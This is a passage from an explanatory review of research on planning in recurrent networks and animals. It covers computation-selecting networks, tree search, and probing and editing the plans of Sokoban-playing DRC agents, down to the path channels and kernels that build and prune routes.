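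This matches the agent's behaviour, but it does not show that replay caused the rat's choice. A rat that already intended to go the right way might both replay the right route and follow it. Jensen and colleagues therefore also looked at successive replays within a single pause. The third replay was more likely to reach home, relative to chance, than the first (P = 0.009). The evidence for the second was weaker (P = 0.068). Even this trend could arise if rats tended to stop replaying after a success. The rats also did not wait longer when home was further away. This may be because the experiment imposed a delay of 5 to 15 seconds before each reward, so planning added little to their wait.

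### Choosing which computation to run

The maze agent decides when to run a rollout, but it cannot request a particular one. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a preprint from April 2026, gave a GRU network control over the content as well. Besides ordinary actions, the network can take "mental actions", which leave the environment unchanged and query a module that the designers supply. The module's answer is part of the network's next input. Every query has a cost c, and training maximises the reward that remains after these costs:

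J = E[external reward − Σ c, summed over all queries]

A query is therefore worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the final choice by more than it costs.

Chen and colleagues first tested this on choices between two or three snacks. The network was not given the snacks' values, but it could query one snack at a time for a noisy sample of its value. Each query carried a penalty of 0.005 if it was about the same snack as the last query, or 0.12 if it was about a different one. The network could stop querying and choose a snack at any time.

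Bayes' rule specifies how much each sample should count. Snack values varied around 0.087 with a standard deviation of 4.33, and the samples had a standard deviation of 7. The weight of the first sample is therefore

(1/7²) / (1/4.33² + 1/7²) = 0.28

If the first sample is 10, the estimate rises from 0.087 to about 2.8. The weight falls to 0.22 for the second sample and 0.18 for the third, because each new sample is combined with more earlier evidence.

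The network's hidden state followed this pattern. In the task with two snacks, each snack's estimated value had its own direction in the activity, and later samples moved the activity less. Linear probes recovered the estimates and their precision almost perfectly. Mikulik and colleagues could recover similar quantities from untrained networks, so the probe results alone are weak evidence, but the network's choices support the same interpretation. The network tended to sample the snack it had sampled less, and with three snacks it soon stopped sampling the worst one. People's eye movements and the optimal strategy both show these tendencies.

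Chen and colleagues also compared their network with monkeys choosing between two pictures. Activity in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuation, alternated between the values of the two options. The network's activity alternated too, partly because the network was designed to sample one option at a time and the probe was trained to read the value of the option just sampled. In both the monkeys and the network, activity alternated more often before a wrong choice, a similarity that is less predictable from the design.

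None of these choices involves planning, because choosing a snack or a picture ends the trial. So a network can learn to control its own computation without predicting where its actions lead.

### Searching a tree

Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks does require planning. Every trial has a new tree of 11 states, each with a reward or penalty of up to 8 points. The network first queries states, then follows a path from the root to an end state. Each query reduces the network's reward by 0.24 and returns the state's reward, its parent and its children.

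The designers allowed a state to be queried only after its parent, so the search had to start at the root and work forwards. The network learned which branch to explore next and when to stop. It tended to explore states at the end of paths that had earned more reward so far, and so did people who performed the same task while a camera tracked their eyes.

The network also learned part of the evaluation. In a full calculation, the value Q of a parent state is its own reward plus the value of its better child:

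Q(parent) = r(parent) + max Q(child)

Suppose one child is worth 1 and the other is unknown and counts as 0. If a query reveals that the second child is worth 4, the parent's value rises by 3. The network's preference for the parent rose in cases like this, and rose less if the new reward did not exceed the value of the other child. If the first child is instead worth −4 and the unknown second child turns out to be worth −2, the parent's value should fall by 2, but the network did not lower its preference. Its updates were optimistic, though Chen and colleagues found that this had little effect on its behaviour.

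This is better evidence of learned evaluation than the maze agent provides, because nobody programmed the network to combine rewards along a path. The rewards were random, so the query results caused the changes in preference that followed. But the module looked up transitions and rewards in the true tree, so the network did not predict them itself.

### A loop of nine objects

The final task comes from *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess, 2024), which used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to measure the magnetic fields produced by people's brain activity. Participants learned the order of nine objects in a one-way loop. Each object had one of three colours and one of three categories. On each trial, participants received an offer that named a starting object, a rewarded feature and a feature that ended the walk around the loop. An object with the rewarded feature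 earned 2 points, and any other object lost 1. For example, if animals were rewarded and red ended the walk, a walk past a green fruit, a yellow animal and a red animal would be worth −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 points. Participants had to accept offers with a positive total and reject the rest.

Vikbladh and colleagues selected participants whose choices suggested step-by-step planning. They compared brain activity on trials that started at one object with activity on trials that started one object earlier. The two patterns matched best when one was shifted in time by a constant lag. Step-by-step simulation would produce such a lag, because a simulation that starts one object earlier reaches each later object one step later. This lagged match appeared first in the hippocampus and, a week later, in the prefrontal cortex as well.

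Chen and colleagues trained a 64-unit network on the same offers. The network could query any of the nine objects for a penalty of 0.02, and the answer gave the object's features, whether it was rewarded and whether it ended the walk. After training, 97% of queries were for the next object in the loop. When Chen and colleagues applied the same analysis to the hidden state, the best match shifted by one time step, as they had expected from the MEG results.

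The shift is a weak test of whether the network and the brain plan in the same way. A network that queries the objects in order receives the same answers one step later when it starts one object earlier, and its hidden state will tend to reflect this delay. The design also pushed the network towards simulation. The network did not receive the rewarded feature or the stopping feature directly, so it could judge an offer only by making queries. For the first quarter of training, queries about objects outside the walk incurred an extra penalty, which gradually fell to zero.

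Even so, the network learned something about transitions. It had to store the order of the loop itself, because the module described the queried object but did not identify the next one. It also had to add up the results and turn them into a decision. On the first two checks, the case that it learned a model is therefore stronger than for the tree-search network, which received the connections between states from the module.

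The fourth check is only half complete. The rewarded and stopping features varied from trial to trial, so the network could adjust to new goals. But the loop stayed the same throughout training, so the network could have produced the right sequence with nine fixed associations, each from one object to a query about the next. If the experimenters rearranged the loop, a network with such associations would keep simulating the old route.

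## Evidence that a Sokoban-playing network plans

The maze agent and the networks of Chen and colleagues relied on modules their designers had supplied. Other researchers have looked for planning in networks that had no such modules and learned from reward alone. The best-studied examples play a puzzle game called Sokoban.

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are irreversible. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, which makes the level unsolvable if the corner is not a target.

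The networks in this section trained on 8×8 grids with four boxes and four targets. They received 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, 10 for completing the level, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small penalty for every step. These rewards can make short-sighted moves attractive. Suppose a dead-end corridor has one target at its entrance and another at its far end, with a box next to each. Pushing the nearer box onto the entrance target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the other box. The agent should first push the nearer box aside so that it can reach the other, which may be ten or more squares away.

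Memorising solutions would not help much, because the training set has 900,000 levels and the test levels are new. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every level efficiently as levels get larger.

### A memory for every square

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to find out whether a network could learn to plan without a structure designed for planning. It handles each observation in four steps:

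1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. It uses convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every square and combine information from that square and its neighbours.
2. A stack of D recurrent layers updates its memory. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose memory is itself a grid, so every square of the board has its own block of memory.
3. The stack repeats the update N times with the same observation and the same weights.
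4. A small output network turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

With three rounds, the update is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

where s is the memory of all the layers and i_t is the encoded observation. A DRC(3,3) has three layers and three rounds per time step. Guez and colleagues trained it with a model-free actor-critic method, similar to the one behind the bandit networks, and supplied no model or search procedure.

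The design still suits the game because the memory has the same layout as the board. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, whose memory has no spatial layout, the share of test levels solved fell from 99% to 74%.

### The behavioural evidence

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with a vast number of new situations, to learn from relatively little data and to perform better with more time to think. On unseen levels, the DRC learned faster than its competitors and ended up ahead of them:

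| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, not recurrent) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (learned model, partly learned search) | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC (built like a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network (built like dynamic programming) | 12% | 56% |

When training used only 10,000 different levels, the gap between success on training levels and on test levels was 6.5 percentage points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1). On levels with seven boxes, more than in training, the larger network's performance dropped by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%.

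These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they are weak evidence for planning. Convolutions apply what the network learns in one part of the board to every other part, which helps with new levels whether or not the network plans. The ResNet also solved 96% of levels without carrying any computation over from one move to the next.

Tests of extra thinking time provide more specific evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the networks had more time to compute but received no new information. On a set of harder levels, which a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts, the DRC networks' success rate rose by about 5%. A network with ordinary LSTM layers did not improve.

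But extra computation can help without planning. The memory is blank at the start of a level, so the first rounds may just build a description of the board. Information from distant squares also takes time to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own 1.29-million-parameter DRC(3,3) and found a similar benefit. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions tended to need more thinking steps.

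On levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. This fits the idea that thinking time prevents greedy first moves. The thinking time that a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined, so if the network searches, it does so differently from A*.

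The agent sometimes gained thinking time by itself. It walked in a loop and returned to its starting square without touching a box. Every step costs reward, so training should remove such loops unless they bring some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of them, most of which began in the first five steps of a level, and tested in three ways whether their purpose was to gain time:

- They forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start. About 75% of the early loops disappeared.
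- They replaced each loop with standing still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost than moving. As that cost fell, standing still replaced many of the steps in loops, while the total number of steps spent on either stayed roughly constant.

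The replacement test is the most convincing of these, because it gave the network the same amount of time without the walking. The retraining test is harder to interpret, since the share of levels solved also fell from 70% to 60%. Together they are good evidence that reward training had taught the network to delay when more computation would help. The maze agent in the previous section learned something similar, but it had a separate action for simulation, while the Sokoban agent had only ordinary moves. None of these tests shows what the network computes during the delay.

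### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They expected a planning network to represent the future square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours. They therefore gave every square two labels:

- **Agent movement:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.
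- **Box movement:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up, and no other box will move. The three squares that the box leaves are labeled "right", "right" and "up", and all other squares are labeled "never". Once the box has left the first square, that square's label also changes to "never". The labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the experimenters could fill them in only after the agent had finished.

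Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each square's label from the network's memory. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers stored at that square and had 160 weights. A second set used the surrounding 3×3 squares. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. To prevent this, they scored each label separately with the F1 score. It combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases that it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the five labels, the scores were:

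| Input to the probe | Agent movement | Box movement |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Memory at 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board at 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. A larger window helped the raw-board probes far more than the memory probes, which suggests that the network stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square.

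The comparison with the raw board shows that the probes did not work out the routes themselves from the local layout. But it favors the probes of the network's memory, because a probe of one raw square receives only that square's contents, while the memory at that square already combines information from elsewhere on the board.

The decoded information is more like a map than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest ones, but they did only slightly better than the same probes given the raw board. The map does not specify which box the agent will push first, and it gives only one direction for a square that the agent will cross twice.

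Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hardest levels, where greedy play fails. Their box-movement probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, although they left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming.

### Routes that change before the agent moves

If the map is a plan in progress, it should change as the agent computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 rounds of computation, and applied the probes after every round. Across the 1,000 levels tested, the maps decoded from all three layers became steadily better over those rounds at predicting what the agent later did.

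Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same during the agent's loops. At the start of a loop, the box-movement map had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same step in other levels. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. Some of this difference may arise because a poor map has more room to improve.

A rising score has another limitation. It shows that the map is getting closer to the agent's later behaviour, but not that the planned behaviour is getting better. Levels with a blocked corridor, like the one described earlier, provide a better test because the greedy plan always fails in them. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

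| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the first decoded map showed the agent moving straight into the near box. Over the next rounds of computation, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the map changed, and the agent pushed the near box aside. The extra computation therefore corrected the plan.

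On its own, the dependence on corridor length would be less convincing evidence of planning, because any computation that relied on information from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor. In this network, information spreads by one square per layer in each round, or nine squares per time step, apart from a summary of the whole board that reaches every square at once.

Other decoded maps look as if the network were checking its routes. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a corridor where the agent could not have got into position to push it further, then showed a longer route. In another, two boxes had routes to the same target until one was rerouted to another. Several routes often grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, in which searches from the start and the goal meet in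 the middle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced the process to particular connections in a network of this type.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls while the agent was playing, which never happened in training. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the map changed to a working detour in all five levels shown. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. The four checks require correct adjustment to changed transitions, and the response to new walls is a good example. But the levels were handmade, there were few examples, and the rules for pushing a box stayed the same.

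It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. They also found no evidence that the network holds several complete plans at once, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the best. It could instead keep one plan and repair it wherever it fails. This would still meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning if the repairs depended on predicted consequences, but it would not be search in the usual sense.

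### Overwriting the plan

The experiments so far leave open whether the agent acts on the map. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short way in both. The probes had found a direction in the network's activity for each label, so the experimenters could write a label k onto a square by adding its direction w_k to the memory g at that square:

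g′ = g + w_k

The researchers wrote "never" onto the short route at every time step. They also wrote an arrow onto the start of the long route and renewed it until the agent had followed it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar magnitude.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random |
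|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits also made the rest of the long route appear in the decoded map, beyond the edited squares. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes found.

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely. They probably succeeded so often because these levels have only two routes, so disrupting the short one makes the other more likely. Writing "never" along the whole short route raises the same concern, since it may simply block that route. When Bush and colleagues wrote only the arrow, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The arrow's own effect is therefore clearer for boxes.

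Another experiment links the map to thinking time. Bush and colleagues used 200 blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without extra thinking time. They wrote a single arrow onto the target at the entrance, as if the agent already planned to step into the corridor there. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at making the agent push the near box aside without any thinking steps. The edit left the squares under the agent and the box unchanged, so the agent's first moves changed because of a step planned for later. This is hard to explain if thinking steps only help the network build up a description of the board. Directly editing the near box's planned direction worked no better than a random edit in the second layer, but much better in the third. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in or just after the second layer,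 and updates the boxes' routes in the third.

All of these levels were handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on the hardest standard levels, with 24,000 interventions at many different moments. They moved the activity h only as far as needed for the probe's output to reach a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's direction, and h·p is its output before the edit. For the direction probes, they also set the outputs for the other directions and for "never" to zero. They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit. The "best of three" column counts a case as a success if at least one of three alternative edits worked.

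| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent fills next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing activations along the probe's vector rarely changed what the agent did. Only edits to the planned directions of boxes had a strong effect.

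This seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' results, in which editing the agent's path worked better than editing a box's route. The difference probably comes from the method, since Bush and colleagues' edits of the agent's path depended heavily on crossing out the whole short route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square. In both studies, an arrow for a box had a substantial effect by itself. The agent's path may largely follow from the plan for the boxes.

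Taufeeque and colleagues designed the "best of three" measure because the network seemed to ignore edits that would have led to an obvious dead end. Such resistance would be evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but the figures do not establish that it occurs. If each edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work in 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they observed. Stronger evidence is that when they stopped editing, the agent in most cases dropped the inferior plan and formed a better one, much as the trained maze networks returned to the better path after a push.

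Taufeeque and colleagues also used their probes to run the network on larger boards. Its output layer accepts only boards of the original size, so they replaced it with probes that read the next action from the third layer. Without retraining, the network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than its training boards in both dimensions, including one of 13×17 squares. It solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The recurrent layers can therefore plan on boards larger than those they were trained on, though much less reliably.

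### Plans and thinking time during training

If the agent uses the map to plan, it should not benefit from thinking steps before it has learned to form the map. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes to read the map and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network solved with five thinking steps but not without them. This count correlated strongly with how well the probes could read the map, and the benefit became reliable only once they could read it well. The copies that could improve their map during thinking steps were also the ones that solved more levels with those steps.

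The correlation fits the planning hypothesis, but many abilities improve together early in training. Copies of the network from early in training also behave more erratically, so their future moves are harder to predict whatever the network represents. The interventions are much better evidence that the map affects the network's behavior.

In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew slightly on the hardest levels until about 200 million training steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They speculate that the network had become better at taking extra time on its own when needed, so it gained less from forced thinking steps.

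### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated the main tests on DRC agents with different numbers of layers and rounds, trained for 100 million steps. The most informative one has nine layers but only one round per time step, so it lacks the repeated updates that distinguish the DRC from an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and a further 5.3% of medium levels when given five thinking steps. Its later layers contained the same kind of map, and editing the map changed the agent's behaviour. An agent with one layer and nine rounds also formed editable maps but gained only 0.8% from thinking steps, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to whether a network plans.

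Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. This network has no memory, so it cannot benefit from thinking steps, because standing still only gives it the same input and output again. Box movements became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and agent movements up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network works out the routes of the boxes first and its own path afterwards, using successive layers where a recurrent network would use successive rounds of computation. In two of the four levels shown, the decoded map contained a successful plan by the tenth block.

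Interventions on the ResNet worked very well in the first block, although the probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in this block and refines it later, but they describe the ResNet results as preliminary. The first-block interventions are weaker evidence for a plan than the DRC results, because an edit so close to the input might act like a change to the board itself. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan with causal effects in a ResNet.

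In their other extension, Bush and colleagues study a DRC that plays Mini PacMan instead of Sokoban. The agent collects food in a randomly generated maze while ghosts chase it. For 20 turns after it eats a special pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them. Planning is harder to define here than in Sokoban, because the ghosts respond to the agent's moves and the level has no fixed pairs of starting points and goals. Bush and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence of planning, but the results come from probes, so they do not establish whether a plan causes the agent's moves. Like Sokoban, Mini PacMan takes place on a grid, which matches the layout of the DRC's memory. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in an environment without such a match.

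## How the Sokoban network builds and corrects its plans

The probes found an editable map of future moves inside the DRC but could not show how the network produces it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out that the network relied on multi-step heuristics. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they looked for the mechanism in the weights of a DRC(3,3) trained for 2 billion steps. Several automated methods for finding circuits did not work on this network, so they inspected its parts one by one. The study first appeared in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

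### A direction for every square

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues call the channels that hold the plan "path channels". A strong value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They found 20 channels for box directions, 10 for the agent's own path and 29 that combine several directions.

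Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two directions for the same square, whereas the decoded maps had room for only one. Suppose the agent will push one box off a square to the right and later push another box off the same square downward. The later push is stored in a long-term "down" channel, because the active short-term "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, the block ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

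To test whether these channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activity in whole groups of channels with activity cached from a single step. Replacing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so group size does not explain the difference.

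Much of the LSTM's machinery turned out to matter little. When the researchers replaced the cell memory carried over from the previous time step with its average, performance fell by 21.3%. Doing the same to the forget gate, which controls how much of that memory survives, cost only 2.7%. Averaging the hidden state h or any other gate left the network unable to solve a single level. The update is therefore roughly

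h ≈ o ∘ tanh(μ + i ∘ j)

where μ is a constant, i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. The network computes i, j and o by convolution from the observation, the layer below and the layer's own previous h. The plan's development thus depends mainly on the kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel influences another.

### Extending a route from both ends

The network starts routes from both ends, the box and the target, as Bush and colleagues had seen in their decoded maps. Kernels that process the observation detect a box a few squares away and activate squares in the direction it could travel. For a target, they activate squares from which a box could be pushed towards it.

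Plan extension kernels then lengthen these routes. A linear kernel continues a route in the same direction, and a turn kernel passes activity to a channel for another direction. In outline, with x counting squares to the right and y counting squares upwards, the "right" channel changes like this:

right(x, y) ← a[right(x−1, y) + right(x+1, y)] + b[up(x, y−1) + up(x+1, y) + …]

The first term extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from x−1 arrives at x. The second extends it backwards from x+1. The terms with "up" do the same for routes that turn, and the dots stand for matching terms with "down". The weight a is larger than b, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

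Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as a transition model because they encode how each action changes a position. The weights do not always fit this outline neatly. Many of the kernels that connect the "box down" channels to each other have the expected pattern, but most do not.

Better evidence comes from levels larger than those in training. On a zigzag level that can be made any size, the network succeeded on grids up to 15×15. It failed on larger ones because activity in the path channels faded as a route grew, so routes rarely got further than 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels extend routes, strengthening them should extend the routes further. The researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. On another level, which it had solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30, it now succeeded up to 40×40.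 A factor of 1.4 made the activity chaotic, and the plan got stuck in a loop. The test changed many weights at once, so it supports the general account more than the role of any one kernel.

### Removing steps that lead nowhere

A route must also stop at the right place. The extension kernels spill activity into the squares occupied by the box and the target, where other channels subtract it. Walls receive strongly negative values. The extension kernels spread these values along the route too, which weakens the last step before the wall, then the step before that. Once the blocked direction is weak enough, another direction can take over.

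In one 20×20 level, the network extended a route backwards from the target to a junction where it could go straight or turn. The route went straight, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activity then travelled back from the second wall to the junction, the other branch became active, and that branch met the route from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed branch and planned a route through the wall.

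Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on 512 levels. They selected moments when the activity on a planned square had fallen by more than half in one step, just after the activity on a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as avoiding positions from which a box can't be recovered.

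The test exaggerates the effect somewhat. Changing a neighbour from −1 to +1 removes a negative influence but also adds a positive one, which could keep the square active even if something else had caused its activation to fall. Setting the neighbour to 0 would remove the negative influence without adding a positive one. Still, the route through the wall is hard to explain unless negative values account for most of the pruning.

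*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a related method in an earlier, simpler network from the same line of research. That network marked dead ends as negative and worked back from them. At a junction, it continued with a negative mark if all the branches so far were negative, and with a positive mark if any branch was positive. This rule relies on the maze having no loops. A Sokoban board usually has many loops, so the Sokoban network also needs a way to choose between routes that both work.

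### Choosing between routes

Within the short-term channels, different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. This inhibition does not apply to the long-term channels, so a plan for later can coexist with a conflicting plan for now.

The researchers tested this on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes began with similar activity, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This tests the connection directly, but only on a single level built for the purpose.

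### A small level by hand

The following level is an illustration with made-up weights, not output from the network. The agent starts on C1, and every empty square is open floor.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | |
| B | | | | | |
| C | agent | box | | wall | goal |
| D | | | | | |

The direct route runs right along row C, but the wall on C4 blocks it. The illustration uses five rules:

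- The box starts a route by writing 1 into the "right" channel on C2. The goal starts another by writing 1 into the "down" channel on B5, the square above it.
- In each round, a route grows by one square. Going straight copies the full value, and turning copies half of it.
- If a route runs into a wall, the wall's value becomes −1, and in the next round this is added to the square before it.
- If two routes support the same direction on a square, their values add up.
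- On each square, only the strongest direction stays active.

| Round | C2 right | C3 right | C3 up | C4 right (wall) | B3 right | B4 right | B5 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In round 2, the box's route reaches C3. Turning up there has a support of 0.5, but going right has a support of 1 and suppresses it. The goal's route turns at B5 and grows left along row B. In round 3, the box's route hits the wall, and the goal's route reaches B3.

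In round 4, the wall's −1 cancels "right" on C3. "Up" now wins there, with 0.5 from the box's route and 0.25 from the goal's route, which turns at B3. The two routes have met, and the plan is to push the box right, up, right, right and down. The correction removed only the blocked step and kept the first push.

The illustration leaves out all other possible routes, including an equally short one that pushes the box up first. The real network also has three layers that each extend the plan, so a route can grow by several squares per time step.

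### From the plan to the next move

The network uses its plan for each box to plan the agent's path. To push a box right, the agent has to stand on the box's left, so the network copies each planned push into an agent channel, shifted by one square. In the small level, the box's "right" on C2 becomes the agent's "right" on C1. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's current position to the square where it must stand.

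Another four channels, one per direction, pick out the planned move on the agent's current square. The network then spreads the highest value in each of these channels across the whole board in four more channels, from which the output layer reads the action. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited these eight channels to produce a randomly chosen action, the agent took that action with high accuracy.

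This order of events probably explains why edits to the agent's direction rarely worked in the 2024 interventions. If the network keeps copying the box plan into the agent channels, it can overwrite an edit to the agent's path within a few rounds.

After the agent moves, the new observation updates the plan. The kernels that detect the agent and the boxes suppress the planned direction on the squares where the agent and boxes now are, which deletes the step just taken. In the small level, the first push moves the box to C3 and the agent to C2, and "right" disappears from C2. The rest of the plan stays in the hidden state, so the network doesn't have to rebuild it before every move.

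### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels (22%), which they describe as not very useful to the network. A label covers only part of what a channel does. To measure how much, they used linear regression to predict each channel's activity from five features of the present board and 12 features of future moves. They then repeated the regression with only the five present features. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activity.

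| Channels | Number | All features | Present board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 20 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent directions and next action | 18 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Several directions combined | 29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Targets and other objects | 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No label | 21 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that the path channels store future moves. However, a feature with a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a channel's activity. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the correlations as lower bounds, because the features are all-or-nothing and can't represent a route that is still forming or one the network has rejected.

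The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the known circuit does not explain when it switches. It is also unclear why moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the agent follows. The detailed analysis covers one trained network. The researchers were fairly confident that their findings would apply to other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban, but they could not prove it. Networks with other architectures may have learned something different.

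### Is there a value function?

The 2025 version argued that the path channels also work as a value function. The kernels carry information about obstacles and targets along a route, and the winner-takes-all mechanism keeps the route with the most activity, so in that sense the activity ranks routes.

However, the activity is a poor estimate of future reward. The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route to the same target earns more. To test whether the network's ranking reflects this, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network completed both and kept the longer one, even though the extra six squares would lose it at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

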